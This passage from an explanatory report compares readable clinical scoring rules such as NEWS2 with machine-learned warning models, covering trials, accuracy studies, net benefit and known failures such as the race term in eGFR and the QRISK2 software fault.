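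A hospital can go further and have the tool call the rapid response team automatically when a patient's predicted risk is high. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that calls to the team rose and deaths fell after such a system was introduced. The study does not appear to have been randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Automatic calls remove the step that failed in Maastricht, where a doctor had to decide that the score was worth acting on, but they also remove a person who might have stopped a false alarm.

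None of this depends much on whether the tool is a scoring rule or a learned model. The qSOFA alert in SCREEN is far cruder than RISKINDEX, but it came with a form to complete and a list of treatments to consider, and it changed what doctors and nurses did.

### Why trials seldom compare a rule with a learned model

No trial described here randomised patients to either a scoring rule or a learned model. SCREEN compared visible alerts with hidden ones, CONCERN and MARS-ED compared a model with usual care, and MASAI compared a neural network plus radiologists with radiologists alone. These trials can show that a tool is better than no tool, but not whether a hospital should choose a scoring rule or a learned model.

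The main obstacle is the number of patients these trials need. Suppose 3.0% of patients die without any tool, and a scoring rule lowers this to 2.5%. A trial needs about 34,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a learned model would lower the rate to 2.4%, a trial of the model against the rule needs about 750,000. Randomising whole wards, as in SCREEN, raises these numbers further. The tools also flag many of the same patients, who get the same response either way and so add nothing to the comparison.

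Usual care often includes a scoring rule already. English hospitals have to use NEWS2, so a trial of a learned model there would normally test the model as an addition to the score. In MADLAD, both groups of dispatchers kept their rule-based triage program. A good result in such a trial supports adding the model but gives no reason to drop the rule. For mammograms, there is no established points score to compare with the network.

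Even a trial of one new score can be hard to arrange. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* describes SERP, a points score for emergency patients in Singapore that researchers built with AutoScore. SERP had predicted deaths well in two studies of past records. The researchers decided that a randomised trial before its introduction was not feasible, because nurses combine the score with their own judgement, which makes a blinded comparison difficult.

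A more practical design would run both tools silently on the same patients and randomise only those on whom they disagree. When only one of NEWS2 and the learned model flags a patient for urgent review, staff would see one tool's output, chosen at random. Every randomised patient would then help to show which tool is better, so the trial would need far fewer patients. Doctors would still have to accept that nobody knows which tool is right for these patients.

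## How much accuracy is lost on hospital records

Researchers can run a scoring rule and a learned model on the same past patients without changing anyone's care, so comparisons on old records are far more common than trials. These comparisons test Rudin's premise that simple models do about as well as complex ones on structured data such as hospital records.

### Logistic regression against machine learning

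The best-known evidence for the premise comes from Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 in which researchers built both a logistic regression and a machine learning model for the same yes-or-no outcome, leaving out studies of images and signals. They then checked the 282 pairs of models with usable AUROCs for five signs of an unfair comparison. One sign was unclear or biased testing, and the other four were differences in how researchers had treated the two models, such as giving one more variables or cutting age into bands only for the regression.

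In the 145 pairs with none of these signs, machine learning had no advantage on average. In the other 137, it was ahead by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. Poor testing was the most common problem. In many studies, the researchers had chosen variables or tuned settings on all the patients, including those they later used for the test, or did not make clear whether they had. A flexible model gains more from such a leak than a regression does, because it can fit more of the chance patterns in the test patients' data.

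The average difference of zero is compatible with machine learning changing an AUROC of 0.75 to anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The average also includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other machine learning methods, and neural networks, nearly all of which had only one hidden layer. The typical study had 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per variable. A random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per variable as a regression to perform stably, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The review is therefore good evidence that machine learning adds little on small tabular datasets, but only weak evidence about its performance on a database of a million admissions.

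It also compared algorithms rather than the tools a hospital would choose between. A logistic regression uses unrounded coefficients and can include dozens of variables, so a seven-line points score may be less accurate. And if a learned model beats a regression because it had more variables, the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better, but the hospital still gets more accurate predictions from the learned model.

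### Reviews and benchmarks since 2025

Newer reviews report similar results, with a few exceptions. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of routine pregnancy records and compared the best machine learning model with the best regression in each study. The review found no significant difference in predicting premature birth (p = 0.07) or babies small for their gestational age (p = 0.31), but machine learning was better at predicting stillbirth (p = 0.03). Nearly all the studies were at high risk of bias, and only 11 included external validation.

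*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reports a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regressions and 0.81 for machine learning models in predicting which stroke patients will recover poorly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regressions ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 and the machine learning models from 0.65 to 0.98, a spread the review attributes to small samples and overfitting. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) reports a higher average for machine learning than for regressions in predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery, 0.85 against 0.78. However, the machine learning average comes from two studies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

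*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reports typical AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees across the studies it brings together. The two ranges come from studies with different diseases, variables and sample sizes, so the gap may have little to do with the algorithm, or it could understate the algorithm's effect. Comparisons within one group of patients are more reliable, but their results can also depend on the measure. In two American health surveys, a neural network ranked people about as well as other models did, but classified them poorly once the researchers applied a threshold.

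Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by running many algorithms on the same tables. *TabBioMed* (2026) covers 23 models and 94 biomedical data sets, and no family of models was consistently the best. On emergency and intensive care records, tree-based methods remain strong, but tabular foundation models are catching up, according to *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025). The foundation models are large networks that developers train in advance on many tables, so they need little or no further training to make predictions for a new one. They might eventually weaken the argument that complex models need a lot of local data. But their calibration still needs to be checked, according to *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), which compared predicted risks with the true risks of simulated patients.

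Hu and colleagues explain why regression so often suits medical tables. The samples are usually modest, the records contain many errors and gaps, and doctors have already picked a few variables whose effects are roughly linear. A flexible model then has few complex patterns to find and plenty of noise to fit by mistake. They conclude that hospitals would gain more from better data than from more complicated models. This is persuasive for a study of 1,250 patients, but less so for a health system with hundreds of thousands of admissions and new vital signs every few hours, where changes over time may hold information that a regression on the latest readings leaves out.

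### How much depends on the baseline

A complex model can look impressive because its developers compared it with a badly built simple model, or with none. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) re-examined published machine learning papers and carefully fitted a regression or similar readable model to the data from four of them. The table gives the approximate AUROCs.

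| Prediction | Complex model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| A positive Covid test | 0.91 (boosted trees) | Nearly the same |
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | 0.77 (a combination of models) | 0.75 |
| Death from Covid | 0.70 (a neural network) | 0.83 |
| Heart disease, at hospitals outside the training data | 0.77 (a neural network) | 0.80 |

The network for Covid deaths originally outperformed regressions that didn't account for how rare the deaths were. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave the deaths more weight, the regression outperformed the network. The heart disease network was slightly more accurate than the regression at the Cleveland hospital that supplied its training data, but not elsewhere. Four reanalyses can't show how common such reversals are, and the Covid test data consisted of a few yes-or-no answers, which leave a flexible model little to learn. But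 the reanalyses do show that the measured gain from machine learning depends heavily on how much effort went into the method it is compared with.

An existing clinical rule can also be a very weak baseline. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) used national records on 3.5 million Swedes aged 50 or over. A deep network with 2,500 variables predicted hip fractures within two years with an AUROC of 0.88, and a version with 35 variables reached 0.87. Sweden's recommended approach, which looks for people with a recent fracture, reached only 0.55. It found 12% of the people who went on to break a hip and flagged 2% of those who did not, while the network found 84% and flagged 21%. Cox models, the standard regressions for the time until an event, did about as well as the networks with 35 or 400 variables, so almost all the improvement came from using more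 of the record.

### Six warning scores at seven American hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of ready-made tools. It compares six early warning scores on 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of the stays (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or went straight from a ward to intensive care. Each tool had to predict whether this would happen within the next 24 hours.

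Three of the tools are the points scores NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three, eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, are commercial products that Edelson and colleagues class as artificial intelligence. eCART uses boosted trees and dozens of inputs. Epic, which makes the Deterioration Index, also sells the record system that covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022.

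The tools use different scales, so the researchers matched each tool's thresholds to NEWS. They set the moderate threshold to give about the same sensitivity as a NEWS total of 5, and the high threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS total of 7. They did this matching on single readings, whereas the table counts whole stays.

| Tool | AUROC | Moderate level: patients with an alert | Moderate level: deteriorating patients flagged | High level: patients with an alert | High level: deteriorating patients flagged |
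|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 46,682 | 12,711 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 50,512 | 10,924 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 | 29,036 | 7,927 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 37,996 | 8,967 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 | 60,547 | 10,828 |

At the moderate level, eCART would have alerted staff to 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed 66 more who deteriorated. Across the seven hospitals, that is about 24 fewer patients with an alert each day and roughly one more missed case a month. At the high level, eCART would have produced 4,809 fewer alerts than NEWS and detected 1,473 more patients who deteriorated. The median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and 8 for NEWS at the high level, and 22 hours for eCART and 31 for NEWS at the moderate level.

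The Epic index did worse than NEWS, the free points score. At the moderate level, it alerted staff to 6,170 more patients than NEWS and caught 370 fewer cases. At the high level, it raised fewer alerts but missed 2,271 more cases, and its median warning time was one hour. A more complex model isn't necessarily more accurate, so a hospital can't assume that a commercial model is better than the chart it replaces.

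Edelson and colleagues give two reasons for eCART's lead. Boosted trees handle missing values well, as they do readings that matter more in combination. The model also uses the patient's recent history, including the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the previous 24 hours, which none of the other tools use. For example, NEWS gives 2 points at every check to someone with a long-standing irregular heartbeat and a usual pulse of 115, but a model that uses earlier readings can learn that this pulse is normal for that patient.

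The exact margins may be biased for two reasons. First, Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, which gives them an interest in eCART's lead, though not in the strong result for NEWS. Second, staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. If staff responded to a correct Epic alert and prevented the patient from deteriorating, the alert may have looked false. Results were similar whether or not a hospital's response nurses received mobile alerts, so this effect probably explains only part of the Epic index's poor performance.

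### The Danish study

Danish researchers tried to correct for this kind of treatment in a 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study of 2,080,765 encounters at 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. They compared NEWS with an XGBoost model that used vital signs, laboratory values and medical history to predict death within 24 hours. According to the preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, the XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.932 and NEWS had one of 0.902.

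The correction uses propensity scores. Researchers estimate from the record how likely each patient was to receive treatment after the warning score was taken, then give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. In the usual form of the method, if three out of four similar patients received treatment, the fourth counts four times. The weighted results approximate what would have happened without treatment, which is what a warning score ought to predict. Without the correction, the accuracy of the tool already in use would tend to be underestimated most, because its correct alerts lead to treatment. The method can't adjust for reasons that staff never wrote down, and it becomes unreliable where almost everyone receives treatment, as many of the highest-scoring patients probably do.

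*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports the final figures for the gain as net benefit, which subtracts weighted false alarms from correct alerts. At whichever risk threshold favoured it most, the XGBoost model made the equivalent of 1.9 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients than NEWS. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 for patients with a NEWS total of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 for those with 7 or more.

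The Danish researchers also tested simpler rules, including NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, which a nurse has to measure at each round. Removing them reduced identifications by 0.1 per 10,000 among patients with totals of 0 to 4, but by 60.2 per 10,000 among those with 7 or more. In the preprint, this shorter score had an AUROC of 0.879. Adding age and sex, which every hospital already has on record, raised it to 0.908, slightly above the full NEWS.

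### How a clear gain in AUROC becomes a small net benefit

An increase in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.93 can be the same improvement as 1.9 patients in 10,000, though the first sounds substantial and the second trivial. Suppose a tool's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who will die within 24 hours and one for everyone else, and the alert threshold is set so that 5% of the survivors get an alert. With an AUROC of 0.90, the tool catches 57% of the deaths, and with 0.93 it catches 67%.

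Suppose also that 20 of every 10,000 patients die. The weaker tool catches 11.3 of them and the stronger one 13.4, and each raises 499 false alarms. For a ward that would review a patient at a risk of 1%, each false alarm counts 1/99 as much as a death caught:

weaker tool: 11.3 − 499/99 = 6.3 per 10,000

stronger tool: 13.4 − 499/99 = 8.4 per 10,000

The gain is 2.1 per 10,000, close to the Danish figure. It has to be small, because even a perfect tool could gain no more than 20. If 1,000 of every 10,000 patients died, tools with the same two AUROCs would catch 567 and 671 of them, a gain of 104. The AUROCs can stay the same because AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is. In practice, both tools would rank patients less well within a high-risk group, whose members are already similar, but the difference in death rates is large enough to explain most of the contrast between 0.9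 and 78.1.

2.1 per 10,000 is a tiny share of the patients but a tenth of the deaths, so whether it is "marginal" depends on which total it is compared with. Over the whole Danish study, 1.9 per 10,000 comes to about 395 patients whom the model would have identified, or roughly five per hospital per year. Identifying them would not necessarily have saved their lives.

The same calculation works for the Yale figures. Of 10,000 readings, NEWS at a threshold of 5 flags about 57 that precede a deterioration and raises 543 false alarms. At its matched threshold, eCART also correctly flags about 57 but raises only 273 false alarms. For a hospital that acts at a risk of 5%, the net benefit per 10,000 readings is 28 with NEWS, 43 with eCART and 12 with the Epic index. The gain from eCART over NEWS is several times the Danish gain, partly because the difference in AUROC was twice as large and partly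 because counting transfers to intensive care makes the outcome more common.

### Cardiac arrest in intensive care

The largest gap comes from intensive care. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, tested DeepiCARS, a Korean product that combines boosted trees with a recurrent network, which processes a series of readings in order. They ran it unchanged on 30,487 admissions at a hospital not involved in its development. Its AUROC was 0.959, compared with 0.823 for NEWS2 and 0.858 for SOFA, a score of organ failure.

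Intensive care already has far too many alarms, so Gim and colleagues also compared the tools at the same number of alarms. A NEWS2 total of 7 or more flagged 40% of the readings taken in the 12 hours before an arrest. DeepiCARS flagged 77% with no more alarms. When set to flag the same 40%, DeepiCARS raised about one alarm per occupied bed every 22 days, compared with about one every 32 hours for NEWS2.

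Extra laboratory tests explain little of this. A version of DeepiCARS without any laboratory values still reached 0.946, using vital signs, a coma scale, age, sex and the timing of the measurements. The researchers also trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on the same inputs, and all did significantly worse than DeepiCARS. The form of the model seems to matter here, probably because the network can follow how a patient's readings change.

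However, several choices in the study made the task easier for DeepiCARS or harder for NEWS2:

- Three-quarters of the "arrests" were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation, and some of these patients may have died after doctors withdrew treatment. For arrests in which staff did attempt resuscitation, the AUROC was 0.870 for DeepiCARS and 0.716 for NEWS2.
- The main analysis left out readings from more than 12 hours before an arrest. When the researchers counted alerts at those times as false alarms, the AUROC of DeepiCARS fell to 0.938. At the alarm rate of NEWS2, 15% of its flagged readings then came before an arrest within 12 hours, compared with 8% for NEWS2.
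- DeepiCARS carried each measurement forward until the next one, but NEWS2 used only the items recorded at that moment. Staff had recorded the full coma scale at 21% of the readings, so NEWS2 must often have gone without its points for consciousness.

NEWS2 was also designed for ordinary wards. Many patients in intensive care are on ventilators or drugs that support blood pressure, so high NEWS2 totals are common there and don't separate patients well by risk. Two of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepiCARS. DeepiCARS's lead is too large for these concerns to account for all of it, since it remains for resuscitated arrests, but a points score suited to intensive care would probably have narrowed it.

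### Why the studies seem to disagree

Christodoulou and colleagues found no advantage for machine learning, while Edelson and colleagues found a large one for eCART. Differences in the models' inputs explain much of this conflict. The Christodoulou review treated a comparison as unfair if one model had more variables than the other. By that standard, the Yale and Danish comparisons would both be unfair, because NEWS uses a handful of current readings and the models compared with it had the patient's history. When a learned model and a simple one use the same information, the gap in accuracy is usually small, as in the Swedish fracture study, or moderate, as with the falls score at Johns Hopkins. DeepiCARS is the main exception.

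Measured accuracy also depends on which outcome a study uses. Unlike death, transfer to intensive care is a decision that depends on free beds and how worried the staff are. The choice of outcome may be one reason the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier American studies. Researchers at Vanderbilt University counted a call to the rapid response team as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues point out that if staff call the team because they have seen a high Epic score, the score helps cause an event that then counts as a correct prediction.

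The usefulness of a score depends partly on how common deterioration is among the patients. A NEWS total of 5 at Yale and a NEWS2 total of 5 in the Birmingham study had similar sensitivity (0.52 and 0.46) and a specificity of about 95%. But deterioration followed about 1.1% of the readings at Yale and only 0.22% of the patient-days in Birmingham. As a result, for a hospital that acts at a risk of 5%, the net benefit was about +28 per 10,000 at Yale and −17 in Birmingham. A supervisor needs to know how common the outcome was in a study before applying its result to another hospital.

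### When the loss matters

For most patients on ordinary wards, a simple score is almost as accurate as a learned model. In the Danish data, NEWS was within one identification per 10,000 of the learned model for all patients with a total score of 0 to 4. A hospital that gave up a readable chart to close that gap would lose a lot for a small gain in accuracy.

The loss is much larger among patients who already have a high total, where the learned model makes about one extra correct identification for every 128 patients. But a total of 7 already calls for an emergency assessment, so these patients should get attention under either tool. Better ranking helps them mainly when the team can't see everyone at once, or when doctors must decide who gets the last intensive care bed. The Danish figures don't show how often either happens.

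Fewer false alarms may be the better reason to accept a learned model. At Yale's moderate level, eCART found almost the same patients as NEWS with 36% fewer alerts. That saves staff some trips to the bedside on a well-staffed ward, but where nurses have begun to ignore alerts, it could determine whether anyone responds to a patient.

Differences in accuracy can still matter less than what staff do with an alert, as the Maastricht trial showed. Xi describes a fall in deaths after the Epic Deterioration Index began to trigger automatic calls to the rapid response team, although the index was the least accurate of the three commercial tools at Yale. A hospital that responds slowly to NEWS2 alerts would probably do better to fix its response before replacing the score.

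A hospital can also recover part of the loss without a learned model. Adding age and sex improved the cut-down Danish score, and a committee could give points for the worst breathing rate of the past day, which is one of eCART's most useful inputs. Any clear gap that remains is a fair measure of the accuracy the hospital gives up by keeping a formula its staff can read. Edelson and colleagues suggest NEWS as the standard comparator for new tools, with thresholds matched as they were at Yale, and any hospital with electronic records can run that comparison before buying a tool.

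## How scoring rules fail

The main reason to keep a readable formula despite some loss of accuracy is that people can find and correct its faults. Yet published formulas have stayed in use for years, sometimes decades, with faults that anyone could have checked for. Some faults were in the formula, and others arose when nurses or computers applied it. The formulas for kidney function, heart risk and liver transplants need a calculator, so they aren't scoring rules in the strict sense, but outsiders can read and recompute them too.

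### Small changes across a cut-off

The patient who scored 7 on NEWS2 had a pulse of 112 and a breathing rate of 22. With a pulse of 110 and a breathing rate of 20, the same patient would score 4. A score of 7 calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, while a score of 4 calls for a nurse's assessment and another set of observations within four to six hours. A nurse who counts breaths for half a minute and doubles the result gets 22 from 11 breaths and 20 from 10, so one breath can account for two of the three points separating the scores.

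Small changes in several readings can add up to a large change in the score. A patient breathing air scores 0 with a respiratory rate of 20, an oxygen saturation of 96%, a systolic pressure of 111, a pulse of 90 and a temperature of 38.0 °C. If all five readings worsen by the smallest step a nurse would record, the score rises to 6, which is high enough to require urgent review.

Developers still cut continuous measurements into groups when they build models. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020 and found the practice in 67, of which 40 used just two groups, such as high and low. Choosing the cut-off from data doesn't necessarily help. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that a published "optimal"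 threshold may only mark the middle of the study's patient group, so researchers with sicker patients would find a different one.

### Risk hidden by round numbers

Cut-offs can do more harm when they determine who gets treatment. Suppose untreated patients have a 4% risk of death at a blood reading of 2, and the risk rises by 2 percentage points with each further unit. Treated patients have a 6% risk at any reading. Treatment therefore lowers the risk for patients with readings above 3. If a guideline starts treatment at 4, patients with readings between 3 and 4 face a risk of up to 8% when treatment would have reduced it to 6%. In the hospital's records, the death rate would rise to 8% and then drop to 6% at a reading of 4.

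In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched hospital records for drops of this kind. They used a generalised additive model, which fits a separate risk curve to each measurement and adds the curves together. It was about as accurate as XGBoost and neural networks, but a person can inspect each of its curves. The records came from three intensive care data sets covering three decades at one American hospital.

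One curve was for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The severity scores APACHE II and SOFA both have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL, and APACHE II treats higher levels as more dangerous. In the newest data set, which covered 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

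Blood sodium showed a similar pattern in all three data sets. The risk of death rose as sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135–145 mEq/L, but fell again beyond 150, where staff gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

Lengerich and colleagues infer that some patients just below the cut-offs might have lived if staff had treated them like the patients just above. The evidence is suggestive at best, and nobody has counted such deaths. Many people with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and may already be on dialysis, so treatment may not be the only difference between them and patients with a moderate rise. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies, and they would keep the simple scores but recheck the cut-offs against outcomes. Some of the jumps in risk have faded as care has changed. In the oldest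 data set, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps later smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

A learned model trained on the same records has the same problem. It would assign a lower risk to a very high sodium level than to a moderately high one, even though patients with very high levels were safer only because staff treated them.

### NEWS and older patients

NEWS gives no points for age. Its developers considered including age but did not find the improvement in prediction convincing. *Development and external validation of the International Early Warning Score* (Candel, Nissen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they based this decision on a small gain in AUROC, in an analysis that only divided patients into those above and below 65, and that nobody had assessed calibration.

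*The impact of age on predictive performance of national early warning score* (Nissen, Candel and colleagues, 2022) tested NEWS in 14,809 patients at two Danish emergency departments. The study assigned each NEWS total a risk of death in hospital, then compared predicted and actual deaths by age. The odds of death were about twice the prediction for patients over 80 and less than a third of it for those under 65. Adding age to the formula removed the error for patients over 80 and raised the overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. In 50,448 Dutch patients, adding age raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82.

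The error matters near the threshold for sending a doctor. With a NEWS total of 4, a 76-year-old has a risk of death below 6%, while an 84-year-old has a risk of 6–8%. A hospital that reviewed everyone with a risk of 6% or more would send a doctor to the older patient but not the younger one, whereas under NEWS both get the same response. The patients most likely to have suffered are old people whose totals were too low to bring a doctor, though neither the Danish nor the Dutch study counted how many were harmed. NEWS had been in use for about ten years when those results appeared.

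Candel and colleagues then built a replacement, the International Early Warning Score (IEWS), from 95,553 Dutch emergency visits. It uses the same measurements as NEWS but assigns different points, and it adds 1 point for men and up to 7 for age. The patient who scored 7 on NEWS2 would score 6 as a 30-year-old woman and 13 as an 85-year-old man. The patient's fever no longer adds points, but a temperature of 35.0 °C or below adds 5. In the Danish patients, whose data were not used to build it, IEWS had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for NEWS.

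*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) tested NEWS and IEWS on 50,645 patients at a hospital in Rome and found no such advantage. The AUROC for predicting death or intensive care within 24 hours was 0.782 for NEWS and 0.779 for IEWS.

These results are compatible because points for age mostly separate old patients from young ones, and every patient in the Rome study was at least 80. In the Danish data too, adding age left the AUROC among patients over 80 unchanged at 0.78. The studies also measured different outcomes, which matters because Nissen and colleagues found that age was the strongest predictor of death in hospital but did not help to predict admission to intensive care. A score that includes age is therefore better for estimating who will die during the stay, but may be no better for deciding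 which very old patients need a doctor urgently.

NEWS2 still has no points for age. A hospital that adopted IEWS would need new alert thresholds. Half the patients in Rome scored 8 or more, so a trigger of 7 would send the emergency team to most people over 80.

### The race coefficient in kidney function

The standard estimate of kidney function, eGFR, had the opposite fault, because it included a variable, race, that should have been left out. The formula uses creatinine to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. Its two main versions multiplied the result by 1.21 or 1.159 if the patient was Black, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The adjustment dates from 1999. It was based on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about their creatinine levels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy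 harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. The 1.21 multiplier for Black patients raised a result of 20 to 24.2, so a Black patient didn't reach 20 until the unadjusted figure had fallen to 16.5. For a patient losing 2 points a year, that took about 1.7 years longer. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and confirmed that they reached the transplant threshold sooner without the race term. The usual estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly.

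Laboratories typically reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so the adjustment was visible. Yet *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* recounts that the two American kidney organisations did not set up a task force to reconsider it until 2020. The task force recommended a formula without race. The OPTN, the national transplant network, barred race-based results for transplant listing from 27 July 2022, 23 years after the adjustment appeared.

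The new formula did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, so the network also required hospitals, from 5 January 2023, to check their lists and backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Under OPTN guidance, a candidate needed a past eGFR result that was above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it to qualify.

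By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit totaling 51,061 years of waiting time. The median credit was 1.7 years and the largest was 21.2 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. During the study, 7,484 candidates with credit received a kidney, though some would have received one without the credit.

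The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Removing the race term from an old test result takes one division, but the hospital must have the result. Some candidates had never had an early test because doctors found their disease only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals probably had fewer staff to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received credit. Of the rest, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

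### Younger patients and the UK liver score

Critics of the United Kingdom's formula for allocating livers say it disadvantages younger patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation, introduced the formula, called the Transplant Benefit Score, in 2018. For each available liver, it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how many days the patient would live over the next five years with the transplant and without it. The score is the difference between the two predictions, and the patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer of the liver.

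Because of the five-year limit, a transplant that gives someone 40 more years counts no more than one that gives them five. Young patients also tend to score low because the formula predicts that they can survive longer without a transplant. In 2024, Attia and colleagues tested this effect by applying the formula to the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures. The formula predicted that both groups would survive nearly 1,600 days with a transplant, but that without one the older patients would survive about 260 days and the younger ones about 860. The older patients' scores were therefore nearly twice as high, and some younger patients would have had to become much sicker to receive an offer.

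The *Financial Times* brought the dispute to wider attention in 2023, five years after the score was introduced. The score's defenders can point out that fewer people died on the waiting list after it came in, and that death rates there became more equal across ages. Previously, older patients had been more likely to die waiting. If young patients do survive longer without a transplant, giving priority to others can save lives.

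That depends on the predictions, and Attia and colleagues doubt that they are accurate enough. Patients leave the waiting list when they get a transplant, so it is hard to tell from the list how long they would have lived without one. The developers also had only limited follow-up of patients after transplants. A longer limit would count more of the years young patients stand to gain, but would make the predictions less certain. The choice of limit is also partly moral, because better data can't settle whether a liver should go to the patient likely to die soonest or the one who could live longest with it.

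### Mistakes in adding up the points

A sound scoring rule still gives a wrong result if someone adds up the points incorrectly. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) checked 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients at an Oxford hospital in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*. The ward had used its paper score, based on five vital signs, for more than a year. Of the 13,079 complete sets, 16.9% contained a mistake in the points, the total or both. Among all the sets, 1,554 should have triggered an alert, but staff did not record a score that would trigger one in 515 of these, or one in three.

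Mistakes in paper scores were most common when a patient first became unwell, which is when an early warning would be most useful. Staff got 3% of sets of observations wrong during a run of zero scores, but 55% of the first sets after such a run. One possible reason is that a nurse who has written 0 all day expects another 0.

Other researchers have found similar error rates. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how staff recognise deteriorating patients, cites a study by Kolic and colleagues in which NEWS was miscalculated for 18.9% of patients. In a simulation, only 11% of trained nurses calculated the Modified Early Warning Score correctly. Recalculating a score takes less than a minute, but staff on a busy ward may not do it.

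Clifton and colleagues suggest that some scoring mistakes reflected good judgement. When staff wrongly recorded a score too low for an alert, the patient's next set of observations did not warrant an alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correctly recorded alert. Nurses may have sensed that a patient was recovering and scored accordingly. A simpler explanation is that staff missed alerts more often when patients were only just over the threshold, and those patients would be more likely to improve anyway. Clifton and colleagues propose giving the nurse's concern its own points, so that staff can include it without recording a wrong total.

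Computers can eliminate the arithmetic mistakes. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* describes a hospital that added an automatic calculator for its children's score to the electronic record. Before the change, 71% of scores were accurate, and afterwards the scores were accurate in all 998 charts reviewed. The median time to enter a score fell from 54 minutes to 20.

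### The QRISK2 software fault

Automatic calculation can also repeat one mistake for thousands of patients. QRISK2 is a published formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. GPs in England use it to decide which patients to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It was built into SystmOne, a record system that the company TPP supplied to about 2,600 practices.

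The formula was correct, but SystmOne passed it the wrong information. Clinical records store each diagnosis as a code, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said some codes had been left out and others translated wrongly. A condition in a patient's record might therefore not reach the calculation correctly. The problem arose only when the software filled in the form from the record or searched the records for high-risk patients. Geddes explains in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices, that scores were right if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details, or used the online version.

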